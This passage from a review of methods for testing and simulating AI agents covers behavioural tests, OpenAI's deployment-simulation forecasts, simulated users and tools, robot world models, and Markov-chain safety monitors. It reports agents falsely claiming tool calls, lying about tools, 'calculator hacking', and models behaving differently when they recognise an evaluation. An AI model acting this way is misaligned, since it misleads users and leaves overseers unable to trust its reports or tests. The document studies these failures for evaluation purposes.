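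Checking an agent's claims against its log reduces the need for judgement. In tests covering 23,500 agent turns, Bousetouane found agents that claimed to have recorded something without calling the tool that would record it. A program can establish whether the call took place, regardless of the grader's quality. A person or model must still recognise the agent's sentence as a claim, so the check is only partly objective. Bousetouane is affiliated with the company behind the testing tool used in the study, but others can easily check this kind of finding against the logs.

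### Testing agents as behavioural scientists would

All these techniques start from something a tester wants to be true. Cherep and colleagues start instead from the problem that two agents can reach the same result in different ways. One coding agent may fix a bug properly while another writes special cases for the exact inputs in the tests. One customer service agent may resolve complaints while another immediately refunds everybody. Counting passing tests or satisfied customers does not distinguish the agents in either pair.

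They express this formally. Let $M(\pi)$ be the score of an agent with control policy $\pi$, and let $\phi(\pi)$ be a property that matters, such as its strategy. The score fails to identify the property if two agents have the same $M$ but different $\phi$. A behavioural test adds a measurement $B$ of what the agents do in their runs. Any two agents with the same measurement must also share the property:

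$$B(\pi_1) = B(\pi_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; \phi(\pi_1) = \phi(\pi_2)$$

Under this definition, agents that differ in the property must also differ in the measurement. Recording everything the agents would do in every situation would satisfy it, but would be useless as a test. A good test must also be practical to run and unaffected by irrelevant differences between agents, neither of which the definition requires.

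The practical proposal is to change one feature of the environment at a time and watch how the agent responds, much as an ethologist varies what an animal sees. Cherep and colleagues describe earlier work in which they intercepted web pages on their way to shopping agents and altered prices, ratings and persuasive cues. Because only the altered feature differed, they could attribute changes in the agents' choices to it. The agents were far more sensitive than human shoppers to all the features tested.

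The shopping experiment works much like metamorphic testing with injected changes, but it has a different purpose. A software test checks whether a rule holds, whereas the experiment estimated how strongly each feature influences a choice, and nobody had to specify the correct amount of influence beforehand. Those estimates can then suggest a rule worth testing. Cherep and colleagues also warn that reading a few trajectories after training is unsystematic and prone to confirmation bias, so the experimenter should plan which conditions to vary.

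Suppose two payment agents both process 10,000 orders perfectly on a reliable network, but when no confirmation arrives, one retries immediately and the other checks the ledger first. Their scores are identical, but a single lost confirmation would reveal the difference. A behavioural scientist might find it sooner than a tester with a checklist, by asking what the agent does when each message in turn fails to arrive. But the definition still starts with a property that someone cares about, so it cannot guarantee that anyone will ask the right question.

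### How developers test agents in practice

Most open-source agent projects test their agents' ordinary software much more than they test how the agents behave. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 projects with at least 100 stars on GitHub, a site where developers share code.

| Kind of test found in the project | Projects | Share |
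|---|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 | 87% |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 61% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or attack-like scenarios | 78 | 50% |
| Tests with hostile instructions or other deliberate attacks | 8 | 5% |

The counts cover only public tests and don't measure whether those tests work. Companies may also keep other tests private. Still, the 5% is striking because an agent that reads web pages or email takes in text from strangers.

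Even the conventional tests leave large gaps. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studied ten large agent systems, focusing on the harness code that handles the model's output. On average, the existing tests ran only 44% of its lines. The researchers also planted small errors in this code, a technique called mutation testing. The tests caught 34% of them on average, ranging from under 4% in the worst project to 71% in the best.

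Their own tool, which generates tests for this code, found 122 bugs in current versions, and developers had confirmed 69 of them by the time of publication. It also detected 43 of 250 past bugs from the projects, while the best rival tool detected 2. This is a large improvement, but the tool still missed more than four fifths of the known bugs.

Developers can test the harness, the code around the model, separately by replacing the model with fixed replies, as *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) proposes. These tests are cheap to run and repeatable, and any failure must come from that code, but they don't test the model's own choices. Teams rely heavily on people to evaluate those. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that manual review was the most common way of evaluating agents, followed by model graders, and that teams with deployed agents used manual review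 somewhat more than the full sample, which included prototypes. Reviewing a log doesn't necessarily explain a failure, and 77% of the 38 practitioners surveyed by Moshkovich and colleagues struggled to find root causes.

A few researchers have applied test-driven development directly to agents. In *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026), one model turns product requirements into behavioural tests, and another rewrites the agent's prompt until the agent passes them. The prompt could end up fitting the tests rather than the requirements, so the method hides some tests from the model that writes the prompt. It also applies mutation testing to prompts, in which a coding agent writes plausible but faulty versions that the visible tests should reject.

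One faulty version of the payment agent's prompt might leave out "check the ledger before retrying". If none of the visible tests simulates a lost confirmation, this version will pass them all, and the developers will learn that a test is missing. After they add that test, the agent with the correct prompt may pass and still double-charge when a request is delayed in transit, as Li's models did. Someone has to write another faulty version or another test to expose that error.

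## How well does simulation predict behaviour in deployment?

Injecting a lost confirmation shows how an agent responds, but not how often confirmations will be lost in service or what the response will lead to. Testers use simulation to estimate both before release, by running the agent in an imitation of its environment. In the formula for a trajectory, the control policy $\pi$ stays the same, but the simulator's probabilities replace the environment's probabilities $E$. A forecast can therefore be wrong even if the testers run exactly the agent they plan to release.

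In *replay*, testers give the new system a recorded situation and let it choose the next step. The history is real, but the run has to stop after that step because the record shows only how the environment responded to the old system. In *closed-loop simulation*, a simulated environment responds to each action, and the system continues from that response. Testers can then see what a mistake leads to, but any simulated response may be wrong, and each one affects the rest of the run.

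The shop's logs contain cases where a charge went out but no confirmation came back. The shop can replay these cases to see whether a new payment agent retries at once or checks the ledger. It needs a simulated payment service to receive the retry if it wants to find out whether the customer then pays twice.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI uses replay to forecast how often a new model will misbehave in ChatGPT. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

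1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour, and use its rate among the responses as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations and compare the rates.

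The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, from between August 2025 and March 2026. A grading model checked them for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing facts. The researchers included only users who let OpenAI use their data, and excluded business accounts and chats with attached files.

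For GPT-5.4, the team froze its forecasts before looking at the real rates. It filed a first set in March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed a revised set on 20 April, when the model was already in use. The team first looked at the real rates the next day. The forecasts for earlier models are retrospective.

Deployment simulation was good at predicting whether problems would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with adversarial prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Thirteen disallowed-content rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Simulation predicted the direction of change correctly for 12 of them (92%), and the adversarial prompts for 7 (54%). This is a small sample, but simulation was right in all five cases where only one method was. If the two methods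 were equally good, that would happen about 3% of the time. Three of the five cases concerned extremist content, where the adversarial prompts predicted no direction because they had drawn no such content from any of the models.

Predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of misbehaviour category and model release. This figure overstates how well simulation predicts behaviour, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For the 20 categories in GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for simulation, compared with 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 in each category.

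The simulation was closer than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 responses.

| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
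| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was excellent, and nobody could have made it by looking at the previous model. But the poor forecasts for fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed that success. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The simulation predicted that this behaviour would fall steeply, but the real rate was 21 times the forecast.

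In 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation gave a more accurate forecast than the previous rate. Developers most need accurate forecasts for these categories. However, using the previous rate means forecasting no change, which is bound to do badly on categories chosen because they changed. Developers learn which categories those are only after release, so they cannot use this result to decide beforehand which forecasts to trust.

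The evidence that simulation outperforms adversarial prompts is also weaker for exact rates than for directions. The forecasts filed before release did not beat the prompts by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.13). The revised forecasts did (p = 0.006), but the team later found an error that had weakened the prompts' estimates, and correcting it raised the p-value to 0.047. Still, most errors were modest. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 would be about 7 or 15.

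### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users of the new model send different messages, or because the simulation generates responses under different conditions from the live product. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations after its release. Let $r(X \to Y)$ be the rate of misbehaviour when model $X$ answers conversations recorded with model $Y$, and let $r(5.4)$ be GPT-5.4's real rate. Then

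$$\frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4\to 5.4)}}_{\text{changed traffic}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{environment}}$$

The traffic factor compares the same model's behaviour on old and new conversations under the same simulated conditions. The environment factor compares simulated and live responses to the same kind of traffic, and would equal 1 if the simulation imitated the live environment perfectly. Errors from the two sources can cancel out, making a forecast exactly right by luck. This would happen if changed traffic doubled the forecast and a poorly simulated environment halved it.

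The largest errors came mostly from imperfect imitation of the environment. If the imitation had been perfect, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating responses with different software from the live product's, a problem they have since corrected. A developer can check for such a problem before the next release by replaying the current model's conversations with the current model itself and comparing the results with its known real rates.

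Changes in traffic were a smaller problem, but the models compared were successive versions of one product. In a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues conclude that the most recent conversations may give better forecasts than a long history. However, OpenAI also changed its system prompts during those weeks, which may explain some of the variation.

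Because outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, the team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the replays identified which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. These results are useful to an auditor who has no better evidence, but they are weak support for a decision about release.

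### Evaluation awareness

A simulation can also fail because the system recognises it as a test and behaves differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of real cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99% of the test cases, the testers will measure a violation rate of 0.01%, a hundredth of the real one.

Traditional evaluations are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 full transcripts of its own runs and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each group of traditional evaluations, including coding benchmarks, mathematics questions and tests for scheming. Common giveaways were exam-style wording and requests for a file called `solution.py`.

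OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real traffic. In its written reasoning, the model reasoned about the oversight process in only 0.12% of real conversations and at a similar rate in replayed ones, compared with 62% and 76% of runs in the two groups of alignment tests.

These figures measure how detectable a test is, not how much it distorts behaviour. The detector was a separate copy of the model that had been told to look for tests, and a model that could recognise a test if asked may not do so while working. However, Williams and colleagues found, judging by the model's written reasoning, that awareness of being tested affected its decisions more often in alignment tests than in replay. Replay also uses messages written by real people, which is hard to reproduce in other tests. When a simulation has to invent replies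 from tools or customers, those replies can reveal that it is a test.

### Simulated tools

Replaying a chat requires only text, but a coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task. The result of each call depends on files and services that have changed since the original run, and testers can rarely recreate them exactly as they were. If testers connect an unreleased agent to live systems, it may cause the damage they are trying to predict.

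OpenAI uses a second language model to simulate the tools' replies. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. The model could also run some commands on the copied code and return the real output.

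To measure realism, the researchers showed another model the shared beginning of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it. A judge that could not tell the endings apart would pick the simulated one 50% of the time. The judge and the simulator both used GPT-5.4, and the researchers tuned the instructions for both over eight rounds, so a different judge might still see a difference.

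A realistic reply can also be wrong. If the payment agent looks up an order in a simulated ledger, "one charge found" and "no charge found" are equally believable, but the second will prompt the agent to retry. If the old agent never looked up the order, the original session may not show which reply is correct. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that material from the original session helps less when the new model takes a very different path.

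They therefore also compared rates of misbehaviour. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions with simulated tools, the rates were close to those in the real sessions. This is better evidence than the judge's confusion, but the simulator could consult the original sessions. The forecasts for the next model, GPT-5.5, are a harder test, but the paper does not compare them with that model's real rates.

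### Rare failures and new abilities

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays, and pilots have the same statistical limit. Testers could replay more of the conversations likely to cause trouble and correct for the uneven sample, but they would have to know which conversations those are.

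Replaying old conversations cannot cover requests that users have not yet made. If the old model could not pay bills, its conversations will contain few useful requests to pay one, so a new model with that ability will face situations that the replay did not test. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about such jumps in ability. They simulated only one response per conversation, after finding in early experiments that simulating more did not noticeably improve the estimates.

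The evidence that simulation can find unknown problems is also limited. It would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that was the only new kind of misalignment in the period studied, and it was fairly common. Some graders also rely on a model's written reasoning to detect deception, so they would miss a model that deceived without writing down its intent. OpenAI still uses adversarial testing alongside the simulation.

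### Closed-loop tests of cars and drones

Developers of self-driving cars have long relied on closed-loop simulation, because nobody can stage hundreds of near-collisions on public roads. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) examined four open-source systems: Apollo, Autoware, and the autopilots supplied with the simulators Carla and LGSVL. In their set-up, a generator chooses the starting positions, speeds and routes. The simulator then repeatedly gives each autopilot a view of the road, lets it move and updates the scene. An oracle checks the resulting sequence for collisions, traffic violations and other faults.

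One test method avoids endless combinations of conditions by reducing driving to three situations: following a road, merging and crossing a junction. The hardest moment in each is when the car changes from approaching cautiously to going ahead. The method uses the car's braking and acceleration to calculate starting conditions in which it can only just proceed safely. A safe course of action always exists in these tests, so a crash is the autopilot's fault. If an autopilot behaves rationally, passing the hardest cases implies that it would also pass easier ones.

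All four systems had major defects, including some that caused accidents. Random simulation would probably have missed many of these defects, because they appear only at particular combinations of speed and distance. The study's findings about those autopilots are now out of date, but its method is still a good example of using simulation to find faults. The study was not meant to estimate how often the cars would crash.

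*AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026) proposes automating more of this loop for drones. A language model turns a developer's aim, such as tracking a missing person in a windy canyon, into a scenario and runs it in an existing simulator. It then examines the flight data and suggests harder or slightly different scenarios. The work is an early design with no measured comparison between simulated and real flights. Agrawal and colleagues warn that the language model may invent a convincing explanation for a failure that had several causes, so developers must be able to check each explanation against the data.

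### Simulated and real robots

Robotics researchers have compared simulation with reality more directly, by running the same control policies in both. Some of their simulators are conventional, with programmed physics. Others are *world models*, neural networks that learn from recordings to predict what a robot's cameras will show after each action.

World models can rank policies very well. *RoboWorld* (2026) let eight policies act inside a world model and found a correlation of 0.989 between their scores and a leaderboard from real robots. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies over 90 matched sessions, but its task was easier. The world model received each policy's sequence of actions and only had to predict the outcome, so the policies did not have to react to the images it generated.

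A simulator's results can correlate highly with real results even when its success rates are wrong. For example, a simulator that halved every policy's success rate would have a perfect correlation with reality. The next table shows how far simulated and real rates can differ even when the ranking is good. It includes *SO-101 Bench* (2026), a set of tasks for a low-cost robot arm; *DREAM* (2026), which reconstructs real scenes; and *SimFoundry* (2026), which generates simulated scenes automatically.

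| Simulator | Comparison between policies | Simulated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SO-101 Bench | Carries over to real robots | 9 to 31 points too high |
| DREAM | Correct order for three policies | Mostly 7 to 14 points too low |
| SimFoundry, stacking dishes | Correlation 0.88 | 36 to 66 points too low |
| SimFoundry, storing a marker | Correlation 0.92 | 32 to 44 points too low |

SO-101 Bench advises treating simulated success as an upper bound on real performance. That is reasonable for its own simulator, but the other two show that it does not hold in general.

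A simulator can rank policies correctly and still show large differences that don't appear in real trials. In SimFoundry's dish-stacking task, two policies succeeded in every real trial, but one scored 34% in simulation and the other 64%. The measure of ranking errors was still zero, because the simulator never ranked a worse policy above a better one.

Some of the causes are ordinary physical differences. One policy in SO-101 Bench put an object in a bin in 9 of 9 simulated attempts but only 3 of 9 real ones, because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and the robot easily knocked it out of place. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that earlier world models sometimes showed a robot completing a task after it had failed to grasp the object, which made weak policies look better than they were. In *PrimeSim* (2026), a comparison model scored the three strongest policies 12 to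 18 points too low. Both studies measured error against another simulator rather than real robots, but they suggest that the error can depend on how good the policy is. If so, subtracting the same number of points from every score would not correct it.

*Physical Canvas* (2026) improved a world model's predictions by training it with additional information about the physical state of the scene, which raised the average correlation with real results from 0.602 to 0.885.

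A few real trials can also correct a simulator's estimate. Suppose testers run $n$ trials both for real, with outcomes $r_i$, and in simulation, with outcomes $s_i$, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. They also run many more trials in simulation only, with average success $\bar s$. A simple corrected estimate of the real success rate is

$$\hat p = \bar s + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - s_i)$$

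The sum removes the simulator's average bias. If real and simulated outcomes have equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$ across trials, the variance of the sum is about $2(1-\rho)$ times that of an estimate from the $n$ real trials alone, so the simulation improves precision only if $\rho$ exceeds one half. A better weighting of the simulated results keeps them from reducing precision, but it gains little when the correlation is low. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of robot evaluation, describes SureSim, a method that combines real and simulated trials, and reports that simulated runs added no precision when they predicted the real ones poorly.

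The relevant correlation here is between simulated and real runs of the same trial, because a simulator can rank policies well by their average scores and still predict individual attempts poorly. In SO-101 Bench, these paired runs had the same outcome between 56% and 91% of the time, depending on the policy.

The review also describes how simulation can help testers find unsafe behaviour even when its predicted success rates are inaccurate. A world model built on Google's video generator Veo underestimated how often robots would succeed, but testers used it to find examples of unsafe behaviour that they then reproduced on a real robot.

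### Simulated users

Many benchmarks for customer service agents use a language model to play the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played the customer in the 165 tasks of τ-bench. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models as the customer, and reached 77.8% with some of them.

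The simulated customers were too helpful. They gave all the details at once, stayed polite and seldom complained when the agent made a mistake. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. Telling a simulator to imitate the human habits in the study made it more like people in some ways, but its error in predicting success rose from 0.18 to 0.29. The human results are also an approximation, because the participants were playing customers and had no refund at stake.

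A lower success rate isn't proof of realism either. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) notes that assistants score lower with models specially trained to imitate users, and attributes this to the models' greater realism. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also found low scores with such models, but they blame the models' weak grasp of complicated instructions. One simulated user sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent. This second explanation fits their measurements better, because the specialised models resembled people less than most of the other models did.

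Errors in simulation may also cancel out in the average. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) chose three shopping tasks at each of six success rates, from 0% to 100%, based on five runs of an agent with simulated users. The agent's average with simulated users was therefore 50%, and its average with American participants was 45.2%. The differences were larger at some individual rates. With participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on those with a simulated success rate of 60%. Some of the gap on the hardest tasks may be chance, since an agent can fail a possible task five times in a row.

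The same study found that replacing only the model that played the customer raised the agent's success rate on the full set of shopping tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. Simulated users also represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulation's error was larger for the second group. A company that tested only with simulated customers would not have discovered this difference.

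Making simulated users sound more human does not necessarily make them better at predicting an agent's success rate. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) tested several simulation methods against 483 conversations between an agent and real people, in which the agent succeeded 61% of the time. With GPT-5.4 Mini, the method that scored highest for naturalness missed this rate by 22 points, while the same model with no added personality missed it by 9. They advise testers to compare simulated and real outcomes directly. Their own method matched real outcomes more closely than the other personality-based methods in most comparisons, but it did not always beat the plain model.

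The checks used to validate simulated users can miss faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users, such as changing the user's goal or approving broken work, to test whether existing checks would detect them. Of four sets of checks, two detected six faults, one detected five and one detected none. All four missed a simulated user that favoured one agent, although this changed the agents' rankings. In one set, even the measure best at spotting users who approved broken work scored them higher than normal users in about 99% of comparisons.

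Another planted fault made simulated users leave too early. Normal simulated users talked for longer than real ones, so cutting their conversations short made them look more realistic on several measures. The team's own checks detected all ten faults, but the team had also chosen the faults. The checks test whether simulated users rank agents correctly, behave like real users as a group, and keep to the goals of the particular person they represent. None of the six simulators the team tested was best at all three.

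### Validating a simulator for a purpose

Whether a simulator is good enough depends on what its users want to learn. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a study of world models for robots, examines whether a simulator preserves the ranking of policies, their success rates and their risks. A simulator may do one of these well and another badly. A simulator used to find faults only has to produce dangerous situations that can really occur. One used for forecasting must also produce them about as often as the real environment does.

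Suppose the shop measures that its live network loses 2% of confirmations, and builds a simulated network that loses each one independently with probability 0.02. The simulation correctly predicts that about 200 of 10,000 customers will pay more than once. But real losses may come in outages, so that after one confirmation goes missing, the next is also lost with probability $q = 0.9$. If the agent keeps retrying until it gets a confirmation, the expected number of extra charges for each affected customer is

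$$1 + q + q^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-q} = 10$$

In the simulation, $q$ is 0.02 and the result is 1.02. The shop would expect about 204 extra charges but get 2,000. Its simulator accurately predicts how many customers are affected but underestimates the amount the shop must refund by a factor of ten.

A simulator that is accurate for one agent can also be inaccurate for its replacement. In an example without the outages, 2% of requests produce no timely confirmation. In a quarter of these cases, the confirmation is lost. In the rest, the request takes a minute to reach the ledger. The simulator treats all these cases as lost confirmations. The shop wants to replace its agent with one that checks the ledger after a few seconds and retries only if it finds no charge.

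| Agent | Customers charged twice, simulated | Customers charged twice, real |
|---|---|---|
| Retries at once | 200 | 200 |
| Checks the ledger, then retries | 0 | 150 |

These are approximate numbers per 10,000 customers. The simulator ranks the agents correctly and predicts the old one's results perfectly, so comparing its predictions with past results would not reveal a problem. Its predictions for the new agent are wrong because only that agent's behaviour depends on whether the charge has reached the ledger.

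The shop can discover the problem before it releases the new agent by checking the simulator's parts as well as its totals. For each request that got no reply in the live logs, the ledger shows when the charge arrived, and most of these times will be later than the simulator allows. The shop can also use the method of Zhou, Hsu and colleagues and deliberately break the simulator, for instance by removing all slow requests from a version that includes them. If the broken simulator still passes validation, the validation procedure is too coarse to detect this problem.

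The new agent still needs some testing in real use, because it may react to something nobody thought to compare. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. The shop could test payments in a similar way by recording its forecast, then giving the new agent 2,000 live orders with someone ready to refund duplicates. The real network would cause about 30 double charges in those orders, while the faulty simulator predicts none.

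## What does a mathematical model of the system add?

A mathematical model lets the shop calculate answers to new questions, which in a simulator would usually require running the agent again. If the shop can describe its payment agent with a few states and the probabilities of moving between them, it can work out how the agent would do on a much worse network without building or simulating that network. The shop also has to write its assumptions down, and can then check some of them against its logs. The description always leaves things out, so the answers apply to the real agent only as far as the description matches it.

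### Absorbing Markov chains

A *Markov decision process* lists the states a system can be in, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state after each action. Gross et al. (2026) explain in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers* that fixing the agent's control policy removes the choice of action and leaves a *Markov chain*, in which each state has a single set of probabilities for the next state. The policy and the environment's probabilities together determine the chain. The chain follows the earlier formula for a trajectory, with the added restriction that the next step depends only on the current state, not on how the system got there. This restriction is called the Markov property.

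A state is *absorbing* if the system never leaves it. An agent's run can end in one of two absorbing states, success or failure, and all its other states are *transient*. Let $Q$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one transient state to another. Its power $Q^t$ gives the probability of being in each transient state after $t$ steps. If every run eventually ends, adding up the powers gives

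$$N = I + Q + Q^2 + \dots = (I-Q)^{-1}$$

The entry $N_{ij}$ is the expected number of visits to state $j$ in a run that starts in state $i$. The probability that the run ends in failure is the sum, over all states $j$, of $N_{ij}$ times the chance of failing directly from $j$.

Suppose the payment agent has two transient states. In "call tool" it sends a charge, and in "check result" it looks for a confirmation. Success means a confirmation arrives, and failure means the order ends without one.

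| From | To "call tool" | To "check result" | To success | To failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call tool | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Check result | 0.30 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.02 |

The probabilities are invented, and much worse than a real payment network's. They give

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0 & 0.95\\ 0.30 & 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad N=\frac{1}{1-0.95\times0.30}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.95\\ 0.30 & 1\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}1.40 & 1.33\\ 0.42 & 1.40\end{pmatrix}$$

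An order therefore takes 1.40 calls and 1.33 checks on average, and the probability of failure is $1.40\times0.05+1.33\times0.02$, or about 9.7%.

Now suppose the network deteriorates, so that the agent retries after 60% of checks and succeeds after only 38%. Everything else stays the same. Each call still has a 6.9% chance of leading to failure before the next retry ($0.05+0.95\times0.02$), but the average number of calls rises to $1/(1-0.95\times0.60)\approx2.33$. The probability of failure rises to $0.069/0.43$, or 16.0%, only because the agent makes more calls.

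The chain also gives the probability of success within a limited number of calls:

| Calls allowed | Success, 30% retries | Success, 60% retries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.6% | 36.1% |
| 2 | 83.0% | 56.7% |
| 3 | 88.3% | 68.4% |
| No limit | 90.3% | 84.0% |

A shop that had measured only the 90.3% could not have filled in the rest of this table without more runs or a model.

When the retry rate rises slightly, the failure rate rises by roughly that increase times the number of checks per order times the probability of failure after a retry. Here that is $1.33\times0.097\approx0.13$ percentage points for each extra percentage point of retrying. Applying this estimate to the whole jump from 30% to 60% predicts 13.5% failures instead of 16.0%, because it leaves out the retries that follow other retries.

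The 16.0% is a prediction for a condition nobody has tested, and it assumes that the agent behaves on the bad network as it did on the good one. A language model that repeatedly gets no reply may start checking the ledger, or give up. If so, the other numbers in its row will change too. The shop can test this assumption by suppressing more confirmations and counting what the agent does next, which takes fewer runs than measuring the final failure rate directly.

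### Fitting a chain to recorded runs

Real agents don't come with labelled states. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (April 2026) presents TraceToChain, a procedure for building an absorbing chain from traces (recorded trajectories). It turns each step into a list of numbers that describe, for example, the type of tool, whether the step was a retry and any error code. A clustering algorithm then groups similar steps, and each group becomes a state, such as "plan" or "retry".

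The procedure next counts how often one state follows another. If a trace set has $m$ transient states, $c_{ij}$ moves from state $i$ to state $j$, and $c_i$ departures from $i$ in total, the estimated probability is

$$\hat Q_{ij}=\frac{c_{ij}+1}{c_i+m+2}$$

The added 1 prevents a move from getting probability zero just because it never occurred in the traces. The denominator allows for $m$ transient states and the two ways a run can end.

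TraceToChain then accepts the chain only if it passes two tests. The first compares the predicted number of steps to success with the number in the successful traces. The second checks whether knowing the previous state as well as the current one would improve the predictions enough to justify a more complicated model. When the researchers generated 15 sets of traces from a process whose next state depended on both the current and previous states, all 15 passed the first test but failed the second.

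They also tested the whole procedure on seven sets of 400 artificial traces, where each set imitated a different agent framework. They fitted a chain to half of each set and compared its predictions with the other half. The largest gap between the predicted and observed probability of success within any number of steps up to 50 was 5.3 percentage points. That is a good result, because 200 test runs could easily produce a gap of that size by chance even if the chain were perfect.

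But the researchers generated those traces from absorbing Markov chains with some noise added. The test therefore shows that TraceToChain can recover a chain when one exists, but not that real agents behave like Markov chains. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* states this limit. Nobody had yet validated the procedure on raw traces from SWE-bench or τ-bench, which would first require a stable way to describe each step.

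The individual probabilities are also uncertain. In its examples, the typical 95% interval for a transition probability was about 11 percentage points wide. If the payment agent's retry rate on the bad network were uncertain by that much, between 54.5% and 65.5%, its failure rate could range from 14% to 18%.

### ProbGuard's chain and its guarantee

*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) uses a learned chain to predict safety problems during a run. Experts choose a few true-or-false facts that matter for safety. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of true and false values is a state, and the experts mark some states as unsafe. ProbGuard learns the transition probabilities from traces and calculates the probability of never reaching an unsafe state from each state. If that probability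 falls below a threshold during a run, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

The statistical guarantee concerns this calculated probability. Let $p$ be the true probability of staying safe and $\hat p$ the learned chain's estimate. With enough traces,

$$\Pr\big(|\hat p-p|\le\varepsilon\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

Wang and Wei set $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$. If someone repeatedly collected a new set of traces and fitted a new chain to each set, at least 95% of the chains would give an estimate within 10 percentage points of the true value. The guarantee covers only the error from a limited sample. It assumes that a true Markov chain exists over the chosen states, and Wang and Wei acknowledge that it does not cover a poor abstraction, such as an unsuitable set of states. The traces must also come from the conditions in which the agent will work.

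The chains in their experiments don't have even this guarantee. They used 30 traces per task or driving scenario, but calculate that the guarantee would take between 530 and 100,000 traces for the household agent. For a self-driving car, 185 to 1,016 traces would give a weaker guarantee, which treats every transition missing from the traces as impossible. The stronger version is impractical for driving because the car stays in the same abstract state more than 99.9% of the time, so a tiny error in the probability of leaving that state builds up over thousands of steps. An error of 10 percentage points is also far too large for the shop, which wants to show that fewer than one customer in 10,000 pays twice.

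ProbGuard can still be useful as an alarm, which Wang and Wei tested separately. The household agent used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model.

| Setting | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

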